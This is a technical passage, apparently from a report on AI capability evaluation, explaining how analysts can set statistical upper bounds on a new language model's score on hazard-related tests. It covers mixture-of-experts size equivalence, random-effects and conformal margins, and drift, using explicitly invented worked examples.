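Based on 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, the analyst's dense rule predicts that the invented release will score 50% on a hazard-related test. The table shows how the prediction changes with the dense-model size that the analyst treats as equivalent. All rows assume 15 trillion training tokens.

| Equivalent dense size | Compute entered in the rule | Prediction at slope 1 | Prediction at slope 2 |
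|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion (active) | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 50% |
| 40 billion (joint law, extrapolated) | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 57% | 65% |
| 63 billion (geometric mean) | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 62% | 73% |
| 200 billion (total) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 73% | 88% |

The geometric mean of the two counts, √(20 × 200), is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. It is a convenient intermediate case, but none of the five studies supports it as a general rule. The joint law gives a lower result, and Li's results for recall are higher.

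For a test of facts about pathogens, the analyst should therefore start from the total parameter count. For a test that mainly requires reasoning, the size from the joint law is a more plausible starting point, but it is based on average loss and an extreme extrapolation. Many hazardous tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, require both knowledge and reasoning, so using active parameters alone would be risky there too.

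If a few known mixture-of-experts models have taken the hazard-related test, the analyst can estimate the equivalent size from their scores. For each one, the analyst finds the dense size at which the fitted curve gives the same score, and calculates

w = log(equivalent size / active size) / log(total size / active size)

When w is 0, the model performs like a dense model of its active size, and when w is 1, it performs like a dense model of its total size. Suppose a known mixture with 10 billion active and 100 billion total parameters scores as well as a dense model with 40 billion. Then w is 0.6. For the invented release, this gives an equivalent size of 80 billion and, at a slope of 1, a prediction of 65%. An unusually good data mix would also raise w, so the analyst needs mixtures from several families to separate the effect of the experts from one developer's offset.

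## How wide a margin an unseen family needs

If a new family's offset is like a random draw from the offsets of earlier families, an analyst can calculate the margin from the spread of those earlier offsets.

With the invented values used below, a prediction of 50% needs a bound of 69% for an unseen family. The bound falls to 61% once the developer has tested a sibling that scores exactly on the trend, and would fall to 59% if the developer knew the family's offset. These bounds apply to a release that resembles the fitted families in compute, data and architecture. They are too low if the fitted families are less independent than they look, or if newer families tend to be better than older ones.

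### Offsets drawn from a distribution

Sloth estimates a separate intercept for each family, so it has no intercept for a family without tested models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the intercepts a probability distribution instead. It keeps Sloth's β, the numbers shared across families that describe how fast each skill rises with size and data. Each family has one intercept per skill, and these intercepts come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and can be correlated with one another.

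As in Sloth, the skills determine an expected score μ on each benchmark. The actual score follows a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ). A larger φ means that scores on that benchmark follow the prediction more closely. At an expected score of 50%, for example, a φ of 99 gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, or about 0.2 logits.

Cai and colleagues fitted the framework to 285 models on the 12 benchmarks in the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They chose four skills and linked each to one benchmark: MATH Level 5 for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense and BBH for logical reasoning.

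Families that were good at one skill tended to be good at others. The offset for logical reasoning had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the offsets for mathematics and common sense. But if a developer uses the offset on a harmless test to predict the offset on a hazard-related one, a correlation of 0.5 only reduces the spread to √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of its original size.

### From the distribution to an interval

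To predict the score of an untested model, Cai and colleagues simulate it many times:

1. They draw a set of values for β and the other fitted numbers, to allow for errors in estimating them.
2. They draw the family's offsets, giving more weight to values that fit the scores of its tested members.
3. They calculate the expected score and draw an actual score from the beta distribution.
4. After many repetitions, they take the range that contains the middle 95% of the simulated scores.

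For an unseen family, step 2 has no scores to use, so the offsets come from the distribution across families and the interval is wider. A developer who needs a 95% upper bound would take the 95th percentile of the simulated scores. The top of a 95% interval is the 97.5th percentile, which is a slightly stricter bound.

Cai and colleagues tested their intervals on large models such as Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Gemma 2 9B. They report that "nearly all intervals contain the observed scores" but do not give a coverage rate. The ten test models they name come from only six pretraining recipes, because several are base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. The fit included smaller models from every test model's family, so the result supports the intervals for a family with tested members but does not show how they would perform for an unseen one.

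Most of the width of these intervals came from scatter in individual scores, and little from errors in the fitted numbers. The intervals were widest for GPQA and MuSR, where scores do not rise cleanly with model size.

In a separate comparison, the framework with four skills had an average error of 7.1 percentage points. A rule based only on compute had an error of 14.2 points, or 4.8 with a separate intercept for each family. Smaller models from the test models' families probably remained in the fit here too, although the supplement describes those families as left out, because nobody can estimate a family's intercept without data from that family. The 7.1 points are therefore not a reliable estimate of the error for an unseen family.

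Cai and colleagues also ran simulations in which the framework was exactly true. For most of the fitted numbers, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but for one benchmark's intercept they did so only 53% of the time, even with 200 families.

### What counts as one of the 170 families

Cai and colleagues count 170 families among the 285 models. They treat every fine-tuned version as a separate family because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. Seven versions of a Japanese-language Gemma 2 model therefore count as seven families, as do seven versions of Qwen2 published under the name Calme. A rough count of the model names gives fewer than 40 separately pretrained families, from about 20 developers.

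Including closely related models with nearly the same offset makes the spread of offsets look too small. An analyst making predictions about a new developer's first model should therefore estimate the spread from separately pretrained families, using one fine-tuned version of each.

Cai and colleagues say that their families are a working grouping, not a probability sample of all possible families. They use the random offset to describe differences between families. Their statistical guarantees therefore hold within the fitted framework, and treating the next release as another draw from the same distribution requires a further assumption.

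### Calculating the margin

The same idea gives a simple formula if an analyst works with one test and measures everything in logits. Let T be the standard deviation of offsets between families, S the standard deviation of single models around their own family's line, and F the number of fitted families. The error in predicting a model from an unseen family has three sources:

- The new family's offset differs from the average of all families, with variance T².
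- The analyst knows only the average of F families, which differs from the average of all families with variance T²/F.
- The new model deviates from its own family's line, with variance S².

If these are independent, their variances add up, and the margin is

margin = t · √(T²(1 + 1/F) + S²)

where t is a multiplier that depends on the desired level of confidence.

The analyst can estimate S from the scatter within families that have several tested models. To estimate T, the analyst averages the deviations of each family's tested models, takes the variance of those averages across families, and subtracts the part due to scatter within families. If each family has four tested models and S is 0.2, that part is 0.2²/4, or 0.01. If the averages have a variance of 0.17, T² is 0.16 and T is 0.4.

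With F = 20, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Offset and trend: 0.16 × (1 + 1/20) = 0.168
2. Adding the scatter of the new model: 0.168 + 0.04 = 0.208
3. Standard deviation: √0.208 = 0.456 logits
4. Margin: 1.73 × 0.456 = 0.79 logits
5. Bound for a prediction of 50%, or a logit of 0: 1/(1 + e^(−0.79)) = 69%

The invented value of 0.4 for T may be too small for scores before fine-tuning. Yi 6B's lead over OPT 66B on MMLU was 1.2 logits larger than its extra compute explains at a slope of 2. With T = 0.4, two families would typically differ by less than half that. If T is 0.8, the bound for an unseen family rises from 69% to 81%.

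### The multiplier and what 95% means

The multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound is 1.73 because the analyst has to estimate the spread from 20 families. This value comes from the t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when there are few cases. If the analyst knew T and S exactly, the multiplier would be 1.64.

The approach comes from medical statistics, where researchers combine trials to predict a treatment's effect in a new one. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009), Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed an interval for the true effect in a new trial. That effect corresponds to a family's offset. The formula above adds the S² term because a developer needs a bound for one model's score.

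Statisticians disagree about how many degrees of freedom to use for the multiplier. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) uses a t-distribution with F − 1, while Higgins and colleagues used F − 2, a choice that *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* (2018) calls ad hoc. Both conventions give 1.73 with 20 families, but with three families the first gives 2.92 and the second 6.31, so the margin depends mainly on which convention is used.

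Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, used simulations to test all the published non-Bayesian methods they could find. The method of Higgins and colleagues did not maintain its intended average coverage when there were few trials. The parametric bootstrap, a method based on repeated simulation, maintained its intended average coverage with as few as three trials.

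A method's 95% coverage is an average over all the intervals it might produce, so any one published interval may cover more or less than 95% of new cases. Mátrai and colleagues found that with few trials, most intervals cover nearly all new cases, while some cover far fewer than intended.

In the invented example, 20 offsets have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the true T could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.58. With a margin of 0.79 logits, about 2% of new families would exceed the bound if T were 0.30, and about 11% would if T were 0.58. With only five families, the plausible range for T is 0.24 to 1.15.

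The calculation also assumes that offsets are normally distributed. Mátrai and colleagues note that this assumption is easiest to justify when the differences come from many independent factors. But a single decision, such as distilling from a much stronger model, may account for most of a model family's offset. Large positive offsets could then be more common than a normal distribution implies.

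### Testing a sibling

A developer can replace much of this uncertainty with a measurement. In the invented example, the uncertainty about the new family's position relative to the fitted trend has a variance of 0.168 before testing. A sibling's score reveals that position with an error variance of 0.04, due to the sibling's own scatter. Combining the two leaves

0.168 × 0.04 / (0.168 + 0.04) = 0.032

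The release has its own scatter, so the total variance is 0.032 + 0.04 = 0.072 and the standard deviation is 0.27. The table uses a multiplier of 1.73 throughout and assumes that the siblings score exactly on the trend.

| What the developer has measured | Variance of the offset | Standard deviation with scatter | Margin | Bound for a prediction of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No member of the family | 0.168 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 69% |
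| One sibling | 0.032 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 61% |
| Two siblings | 0.018 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 60% |
| The exact offset | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 59% |

The first sibling provides most of the benefit, and it helps more when families differ more. If T is 0.8, one sibling lowers the bound from 81% to 62%.

A sibling that is off the trend also changes the prediction. The best estimate of the family's offset is 0.168/0.208, or 81%, of the sibling's deviation, because part of that deviation is probably scatter. If the sibling scores 0.5 logits above the trend, the prediction rises from 50% to 60% and the bound rises from 69% to 70%. If it scores 0.5 logits below, the prediction falls to 40% and the bound to 52%. Under the invented values, about one sibling in five would score high enough to raise the bound. A developer who tested a sibling only to justify a lower bound would have to accept the higher one in those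 cases.

van Aert, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, describe the same kind of estimate for medical trials, in which each trial's result moves towards the overall average. In their simulations, the intervals covered far too few cases when the differences between trials were small but not negligible. A likely reason is that the estimated spread is then often close to zero, so the method pulls each result too far towards the average. For a model family, this would mean ignoring a real positive offset because the fitted families happened to look alike.

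The calculation also assumes that the sibling and the release have the same offset. If the developer tuned the sibling carelessly, the bound can be too low.

### A margin from ranks

Conformal prediction ranks past errors, so it doesn't need to assume that they are normally distributed. An analyst fits the trend to some families, then records how far the largest model in each of F other families scores above or below the trend. These F families are the calibration families.

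If the new family is exchangeable with the F calibration families, its deviation is equally likely to take any of the F + 1 places in the ranking. It is the largest with probability 1/(F + 1), so a margin equal to the largest past deviation is wide enough with probability F/(F + 1).

With 19 calibration families, the probability that a new family's deviation does not exceed the highest past deviation is 19/20, or 95%. With 18 it is 94.7%, and no finite margin can guarantee 95%, because the ranks contain no information about how far a new family could exceed that deviation. The only upper bound that still guarantees 95% is a score of 100%.

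The number of calibration families required rises with the confidence level, and a 98% bound needs at least 49. For an interval with equal chances of a miss above and below, *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) gives a minimum of 2/α − 1 groups, where α is the total chance of a miss, so a 95% interval needs at least 39. The paper deals with data such as repeated measurements on several patients, and one of its methods draws a single observation from each patient so that the drawn observations are exchangeable.

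Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the observations. Applied to K calibration families, their method works as follows:

1. Each family gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), which its models share equally.
2. The remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite deviation, which stands for the untested family.
3. The margin is the smallest value with at least 95% of the weight at or below it.

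A family with 100 tested versions has no more influence than a family with one. With 18 families, 5.3% of the weight is at infinity, so the margin is infinite, as in the argument from ranks. Lee and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 95% if families are exchangeable with one another and models are exchangeable within each family. They also show that coverage exceeds 95% by at most 2/(K + 1) if no two deviations are equal. With 99 families, the bound therefore holds in 95% to 97% of cases.

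Models within a family are often not exchangeable, because the tested models are usually small and the release is the largest. Their deviations from the trend may therefore differ systematically from the release's. Using the largest model from every family avoids this problem, because the analyst then compares the release with other families' largest models.

Dropping the assumption that offsets are normal widens the margin only modestly on average. If offsets are normal, with T = 0.4 and S = 0.2, the largest of 20 deviations averages about 0.83 logits, which gives a bound of 70% instead of 69%. But the margin depends on a single family and would often fall anywhere between 0.6 and 1.1 logits. The method also needs 19 families in addition to those used to fit the trend. Lee and colleagues describe variants that use every family both to fit the trend and to set the margin. One of them, the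 jackknife+, usually reaches about the intended coverage, but it guarantees only 90% when the nominal coverage is 95%.

### Ranks with tested siblings

The method of Lee and colleagues cannot use a sibling's score, because it is designed for the first observation from a new group. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, extend it to a group with a few observations already available. For a family with two tested siblings, their method works as follows:

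1. The analyst selects the past families with more than two tested models and picks one of them at random as a donor.
2. The new family is treated as if it had as many models as the donor, and the donor drops out of the calibration.
3. In each remaining family, including the new one, one model's score adjusts the prediction for its family.
4. The other models' deviations from the adjusted predictions determine the margin, with the usual weights. The new family's untested models count as infinite deviations.

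Because the second sibling contributes a real deviation, less weight is placed at infinity and fewer families are needed. If every family has four models, 13 calibration families and one donor are enough for a finite 95% bound, in addition to the families used to fit the trend. The standard version uses half of the tested siblings, rounded down, to adjust the prediction. If there is only one tested sibling, it therefore helps set the margin but does not change the prediction, whereas in the formula based on normal distributions it does both.

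The guarantee requires that the number of models in a family be unrelated to how good they are. This is doubtful for language models, because large developers tend to publish more sizes and may also have better training recipes. The guarantee also requires models in a family to be independent draws from one distribution, which fails if large models deviate differently from small ones.

### Families with a common origin

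Both approaches treat the fitted families as independent, but developers train on overlapping web text, copy one another's methods, and use the outputs of the same strong models as training data. Suppose 20 families fall into five groups of four, and offsets within a group have a correlation of 0.8. The 20 families then provide about as much information about the average offset as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about six, independent families.

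The next table shows what happens to the invented example if T stays at 0.4 and S at 0.2. The last column gives the highest confidence level at which the ranking method has a finite bound.

| Effective families | Multiplier | Margin in logits | Bound for a prediction of 50% | Highest level with a finite bound from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 69% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.85 | 70% | 91% |
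| 5 | 2.13 | 1.03 | 74% | 83% |
| 3 | 2.92 | 1.47 | 81% | 75% |

With ten effective families, the formula still gives a 95% bound only slightly higher than before. That bound depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, because ten offsets are too few to estimate what happens in one case out of 20.

Shared origins can also hide part of the spread. Suppose half of the variance in offsets comes from a common source, such as a popular web collection, and all 20 fitted families use it, so they differ only in the other half. An observed spread of 0.4 then implies a variance of 0.16, but the full variance is 0.32. The margin of 0.79 logits is still right for a new family that uses the same collection, because that family shares the common part.

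For a new family with a different source, the variance is the sum of 0.32 for its own offset, 0.16 for the common part of the fitted families, 0.008 for averaging the rest over 20 families, and 0.04 for scatter. The standard deviation is therefore 0.73 instead of 0.46. About 14% of such families would exceed the 69% bound, and a 95% bound would have to be about 77%. This cannot be detected from the fitted families' scores alone, because they all share the common part.

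### Selection and drift

Analysts can fit only the models that developers choose to publish. This does no harm if the planned release has gone through the same selection. But if developers have held back models because they scored high on hazard-related tests, the fit is missing the highest offsets.

Suppose the top 10% of offsets are missing in the invented example. The spread between the remaining families is 0.34 instead of 0.4, and their average is 0.08 logits too low. The analyst then predicts 48% and states a bound of 65%. If the developer of the planned release has not screened it in the same way, the release has about a 9% chance of exceeding the bound instead of 5%. An analyst can reduce this problem by including closed models whose developers publish both scores and training compute.

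Offsets may also drift upwards as methods improve. If new families are on average 0.3 logits better than the fitted ones at equal compute, only 0.49 of the 0.79-logit margin remains, and about 14% of new families exceed the bound. A rank-based bound doesn't protect against this drift, because the new family is always the latest. If every generation clearly beats the one before, the new family ranks first every time and the bound always fails.

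Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results suggest that equal fine-tuning removes much of the drift on MMLU and GSM8K. For a hazard-related test, an analyst can check for drift by ordering the fitted families by release date and seeing whether their deviations from the trend rise. If they do, the analyst needs to add a release-date term to the trend before estimating T, to avoid counting the drift as random spread.

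The analyst can check the margin more directly by predicting each past family from earlier ones only, adding the margin, and counting how often the actual score exceeds the bound. With 20 families and a correct 95% bound, the analyst should expect about one miss. However, even zero misses in 20 independent families would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 14%.

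## How distance from the fitted families should widen the bound

The margin of 0.79 logits, which raises a prediction of 50% to a bound of 69%, applies to a release that resembles the fitted families. The invented release is a mixture-of-experts model with a new tokenizer. It is newer than the dense families in the fit and may have used more compute than most of them.

An analyst can measure some of the differences between a new model and the fitted families, check how fast prediction errors grew with each difference among past families, and widen the margin at the same rate. Other differences are of a new kind, so the analyst can't use past errors to decide how much to add for them, and the developer has to test the model.

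### Which differences an analyst can measure

Four differences have a natural unit:

- Compute distance is the number of tenfolds between the release and the centre of the fitted data, which is the average of log₁₀(C).
- Date distance is the number of years between the release and the average fitted family.
- Sparsity is log₁₀(total parameters / active parameters). It is 0 for a dense model and 1 for the invented release, which has ten times as many total as active parameters.
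- Loss distance is the gap between the release's bits per byte on a known text and the value the fitted families would lead the analyst to expect.

Suppose the fitted families that match a new release's loss on web pages average 0.70 bits per byte on biology papers, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the release reaches 0.62, it is four standard deviations below that average, and its developer probably used much more biology text than the others did.

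There is no such scale for a network design that no fitted family uses, or for training data that the developer keeps secret. Loss measurements can reveal part of a secret data mix, but only for subjects the analyst thinks to test. A difference in kind can become measurable later. A mixture of experts differed in kind from the known models when all of them were dense, but once an analyst has test scores for several mixtures with different sparsities, they can estimate how sparsity affects the score.

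Models with roughly the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using pretraining loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that this loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

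### Compute and the spread of slopes

If families differ in slope as well as offset, their lines fan out on either side of the centre of the data. A family whose slope is 0.2 logits steeper than average is 0.2 logits higher than its offset implies after one tenfold, and 0.4 after two. Let B be the standard deviation of slopes between families and d the distance from the centre in tenfolds. The difference in slope then adds a variance of B²d² to the earlier formula:

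margin = t · √(T²(1 + 1/F) + S² + B²d²)

The other values are unchanged. The standard deviation of offsets between families is T = 0.4, the scatter of single models is S = 0.2, the number of families is F = 20, and t = 1.73. The prediction stays at 50% throughout the table to isolate the effect on the margin.

| Distance d | Variance if B = 0.2 | Margin if B = 0.2 | Bound if B = 0.2 | Bound if B = 0.8 |
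|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.208 | 0.79 | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.248 | 0.86 | 70% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.368 | 1.05 | 74% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.568 | 1.30 | 79% | 99% |

The first tenfold step barely widens the bound when B = 0.2, because the offset still accounts for most of the variance. If B is 0.8, two such steps make the bound almost useless.

The leaderboard analysis by Hardy and colleagues gives the higher value some support. It implies a spread of about 79% of the average slope for a single typical test, or 0.8 logits for a rule with a slope of 1. This spread probably overstates B here, because they measured size by parameters instead of compute and their groups differed in more than the pretraining recipe. But 0.2 is an invented value, and a developer who wants to use it has to show that the slopes of real families are that similar.

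To estimate B, the analyst has to subtract the part of the spread in estimated slopes that is due to scatter, as with T. If a family has two tested models a factor of ten apart, each with a scatter of 0.2 logits, the error in its estimated slope is √2 × 0.2, or 0.28, which is more than the true spread in the example. The estimated slopes would then have a standard deviation of 0.35, and an analyst who used this as B would state a bound of 81% at d = 2 instead of 74%.

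The formula also assumes that a family's offset and slope are unrelated. If good recipes tend to give both a higher offset and a steeper slope, the two deviations reinforce each other at high compute. A correlation of 0.5 would add 2 × 0.5 × T × B × d to the variance, raising the bound from 74% to 78% at d = 2. Uncertainty in the average slope of 20 families adds less than half a percentage point.

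### Changing the parameter count

Suppose the centre of the fitted data is at 1.8 × 10²³ operations. The invented release is one order of magnitude away if the analyst counts only its active parameters. Counting all its parameters puts it two orders of magnitude away and also changes the prediction. The table uses a slope of 1 and B = 0.2. The 80-billion row corresponds to a mixture weight w of 0.6, from the earlier example of calibrating on a known mixture.

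| Equivalent dense size | Distance d | Prediction | Margin | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion (active) | 1.0 | 50% | 0.86 | 70% |
| 40 billion (joint law) | 1.3 | 57% | 0.91 | 77% |
| 80 billion (w = 0.6) | 1.6 | 65% | 0.96 | 83% |
| 200 billion (total) | 2.0 | 73% | 1.05 | 89% |

The bound rises by 1.19 logits from the first row to the last. The increase in the prediction accounts for 1 logit of this, and the wider margin for only 0.19. The parameter count therefore mainly affects where to centre the prediction.

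The margin should include uncertainty about w. If w varies between known mixtures with a standard deviation of 0.25, this adds (slope × 0.25 × sparsity)² to the variance, which is 0.06 for this release. The bound in the 80-billion row then rises from 83% to 84%. A model with 100 times as many total as active parameters has a sparsity of 2, so the same uncertainty would add four times as much variance.

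### One shift counted twice

An analyst might enter the total parameter count, which already assumes the largest plausible benefit from the experts, and then add another logit because the architecture is new. The bound would rise from 89% to 95%, even though both adjustments account for the same extra experts. If the developer planned to withhold any model with a bound above 90%, this double counting alone would block the release.

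Double counting a shift is harder to notice when the shift is already in the fitted data. Suppose half of the fitted families are mixture-of-experts models, plotted at their active compute, and they sit 0.6 logits above the dense families. They raise the common trend by 0.3 logits and add 0.09 to the variance of the offsets. If the analyst then moves the release to a larger equivalent size, they count the effect of the experts three times, in the trend, in the spread and in the size adjustment.

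The same shift can be hidden in the slope. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses training methods that help more at larger scale. In an example with made-up numbers, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. For a rule with a slope of 1, these figures make the mixture's slope 0.11 logits steeper, which is over half of B in the example above. The joint law's factors of 2.9 at 10²⁰ operations and 3.5 at 10²² imply a slope difference of only 0.04 logits. Either way, if mixtures are among the fitted families, part of B already reflects their growing advantage.

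To avoid this, the analyst can first adjust every fitted family for sparsity in the same way as the release, then estimate T and B from the deviations that remain. The same order applies to adjustments for date and loss.

### How errors have grown with distance

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reports an early test of extrapolation to higher compute, covering 11 architectures at 36 model sizes. The researchers used scaling laws to estimate each model's loss from its size and amount of training data, then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score. They held out the models at the upper end of the curve and predicted their scores from the rest.

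Forecasts one tenfold increase ahead had a mean error of 6 percentage points for average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and the error grew gradually with distance. If such errors followed a normal distribution around zero, one score in 20 would be more than 12 points above its prediction. Forecasts were worst when all the models in the fit were weak and scores later rose steeply.

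Single tasks were less predictable. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but far higher for some, especially those scored by multiple choice. A hazard-related test is usually closer to a single task than to an average of many, so 6 points is optimistic for such a test. The researchers also held out models by position on the curve, not by family, and measured distance from the edge of the fitted data. If that data spans two orders of magnitude, a point one order of magnitude past the edge has d = 2 in the margin formula.

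Error in loss also grew quickly with distance in the OPT predictions by Choshen and colleagues. Their prediction for the 175-billion-parameter model missed by 15% when based on the 30-billion model and by 25% when based on the 13-billion model, though the 30-billion model is only about 2.3 times as large as the 13-billion one.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, explain why errors grow this way. They predict loss from compute with the rule

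L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L∞ is the lowest reachable loss and A and α come from smaller pilot runs. An error in α changes the logarithm of the reducible loss by that error times ln(C/C₀), where C₀ is the compute at which the pilot runs fix the curve. If α is off by 0.01, the reducible loss is off by about 2% after one tenfold and 5% after two. Uncertainty in L∞ adds to this.

This has the same form as the term B²d², but the causes differ. More pilot runs reduce the error in one family's exponent, but not the spread of slopes between families. Zhao and Ren illustrate the widening band with synthetic runs, assuming that the power law and the loss floor are correct. They also note that a new data distribution or training method can change both the slope and the floor. Their work supports letting the margin grow with the logarithm of compute, but it does not supply a value for B.

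### Date

Each year, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that this compute falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but cautions that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

At a slope of 1, a threefold reduction each year adds 0.48 logits a year, and a tenfold reduction adds 1 logit. Like the parameter count, the expected gain belongs in the prediction, and only the uncertainty about it belongs in the margin. Suppose a release comes one year after the average fitted family, at d = 0 in compute, and the analyst expects a gain of 0.48 logits with a standard deviation of 0.25. The prediction rises from 50% to 62%, the variance from 0.208 to 0.27, and the bound from 69% to 80%.

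This calculation assumes a steady rate of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

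A margin set on older families could be much too small after such a break. Suppose those families drifted by 0.1 logits a year and the analyst allowed for it. If drift in capability also became 7.1 times as fast, a release one year later would be 0.61 logits higher than expected. Only 0.18 of the 0.79-logit margin would be left, and about 35% of new families would exceed the bound. Allowing for another year of drift at the old rate would widen the margin by only 0.1 logits.

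But capability may not have sped up this much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, describes a later note in which METR says that two capability indices show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small, and mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep stretch would be catch-up and might not last.

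Capability can also accelerate while loss barely changes. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss. Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics. It judged trend curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, drove the acceleration.

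*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of pseudonymous posts begun in 2024, argues that capability gains roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 but at Anthropic only in late 2025. A developer's first release after adopting a method others already use may therefore jump ahead of the developer's apparent trend. Forecasters cannot tell from the calendar date alone when this will happen.

Measuring the finished model's loss removes the need to forecast progress in pretraining, but capability at a given loss still drifts over time. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* fits a linear rule to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The rule uses the base model's loss and the release date to predict the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At equal loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95%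 confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier.

If the full drift on a hazard-related test is 0.6 logits a year, an analyst who knows the loss might therefore still add about 0.3. The confidence interval for Ivanov's ratio, 35% to 75%, gives 0.2 to 0.45. Ivanov found similar results with loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, so the choice of text is less of a worry here. But the index measures general capability, and a specialised skill may respond differently to post-training.

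### Giving more weight to similar families

An analyst can also handle distance by letting the most similar past families count for more. Ordinary conformal prediction ranks the deviations of past families and treats them all alike. In the version by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, the analyst gives each past case a weight w between 0 and 1 according to how closely it should resemble the new one. For a margin, it works as follows:

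1. Before looking at the deviations, the analyst chooses a weight for each of n calibration families, for example 1 for a close match and 0.5 for a family one tenfold away.
2. Family i receives the share w_i / (w₁ + … + w_n + 1) of the total weight.
3. An infinite deviation, which stands for the untested release, receives the share 1 / (w₁ + … + w_n + 1).
4. The margin is the smallest deviation with at least 95% of the total weight at or below it.

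Barber and colleagues present the method for errors in both directions but extend it to other measures of error. An analyst who needs an upper bound can therefore rank signed errors. If all weights are 1, the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

The main result is a limit on how much coverage the method can lose when cases are not exchangeable:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i · d_TV(R, Rⁱ)

- α is the intended chance of a miss, here 5%.
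- w̃_i is the share of the weight that family i receives in step 2.
- R is the list of all deviations, including the release's, and Rⁱ is the list after the release and family i have swapped places.
- d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

A family does not reduce coverage if swapping it with the release would leave the pattern of deviations unchanged. If the swap would be obvious, the family can reduce coverage by up to its share of the weight.

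Suppose an analyst has 40 calibration families. Ten closely match the release and have a total variation distance of 0. Another 15 are a factor of 10 away, with a distance of 0.05, and the other 15 are a factor of 100 away, with a distance of 0.2.

| Weights for the three groups | Sum of weights | Share at infinity | Possible loss of coverage | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 2.4% | 9 points | 86% |
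| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 21.25 | 4.5% | 5 points | 90% |

Reweighting improves the guarantee but reduces the effective amount of data. A 95% bound is finite only if the infinite deviation has at most 5% of the total weight, so the families' weights must sum to at least 19. With 20 families, ten at full weight and ten at half weight, the sum is 15, and the method can only give a bound of a 100% score.

Weighting improves coverage when data are plentiful. Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 cases whose distribution drifted, and aimed for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.8% of new cases. Weighting the errors raised coverage to 88.8% but made the intervals 15% wider. When they also gave recent cases more weight in fitting the prediction rule, coverage reached 90.7% and the intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones. On Australian electricity data, weighting the errors alone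 raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. An analyst with enough families should therefore reweight the trend as well as the deviations.

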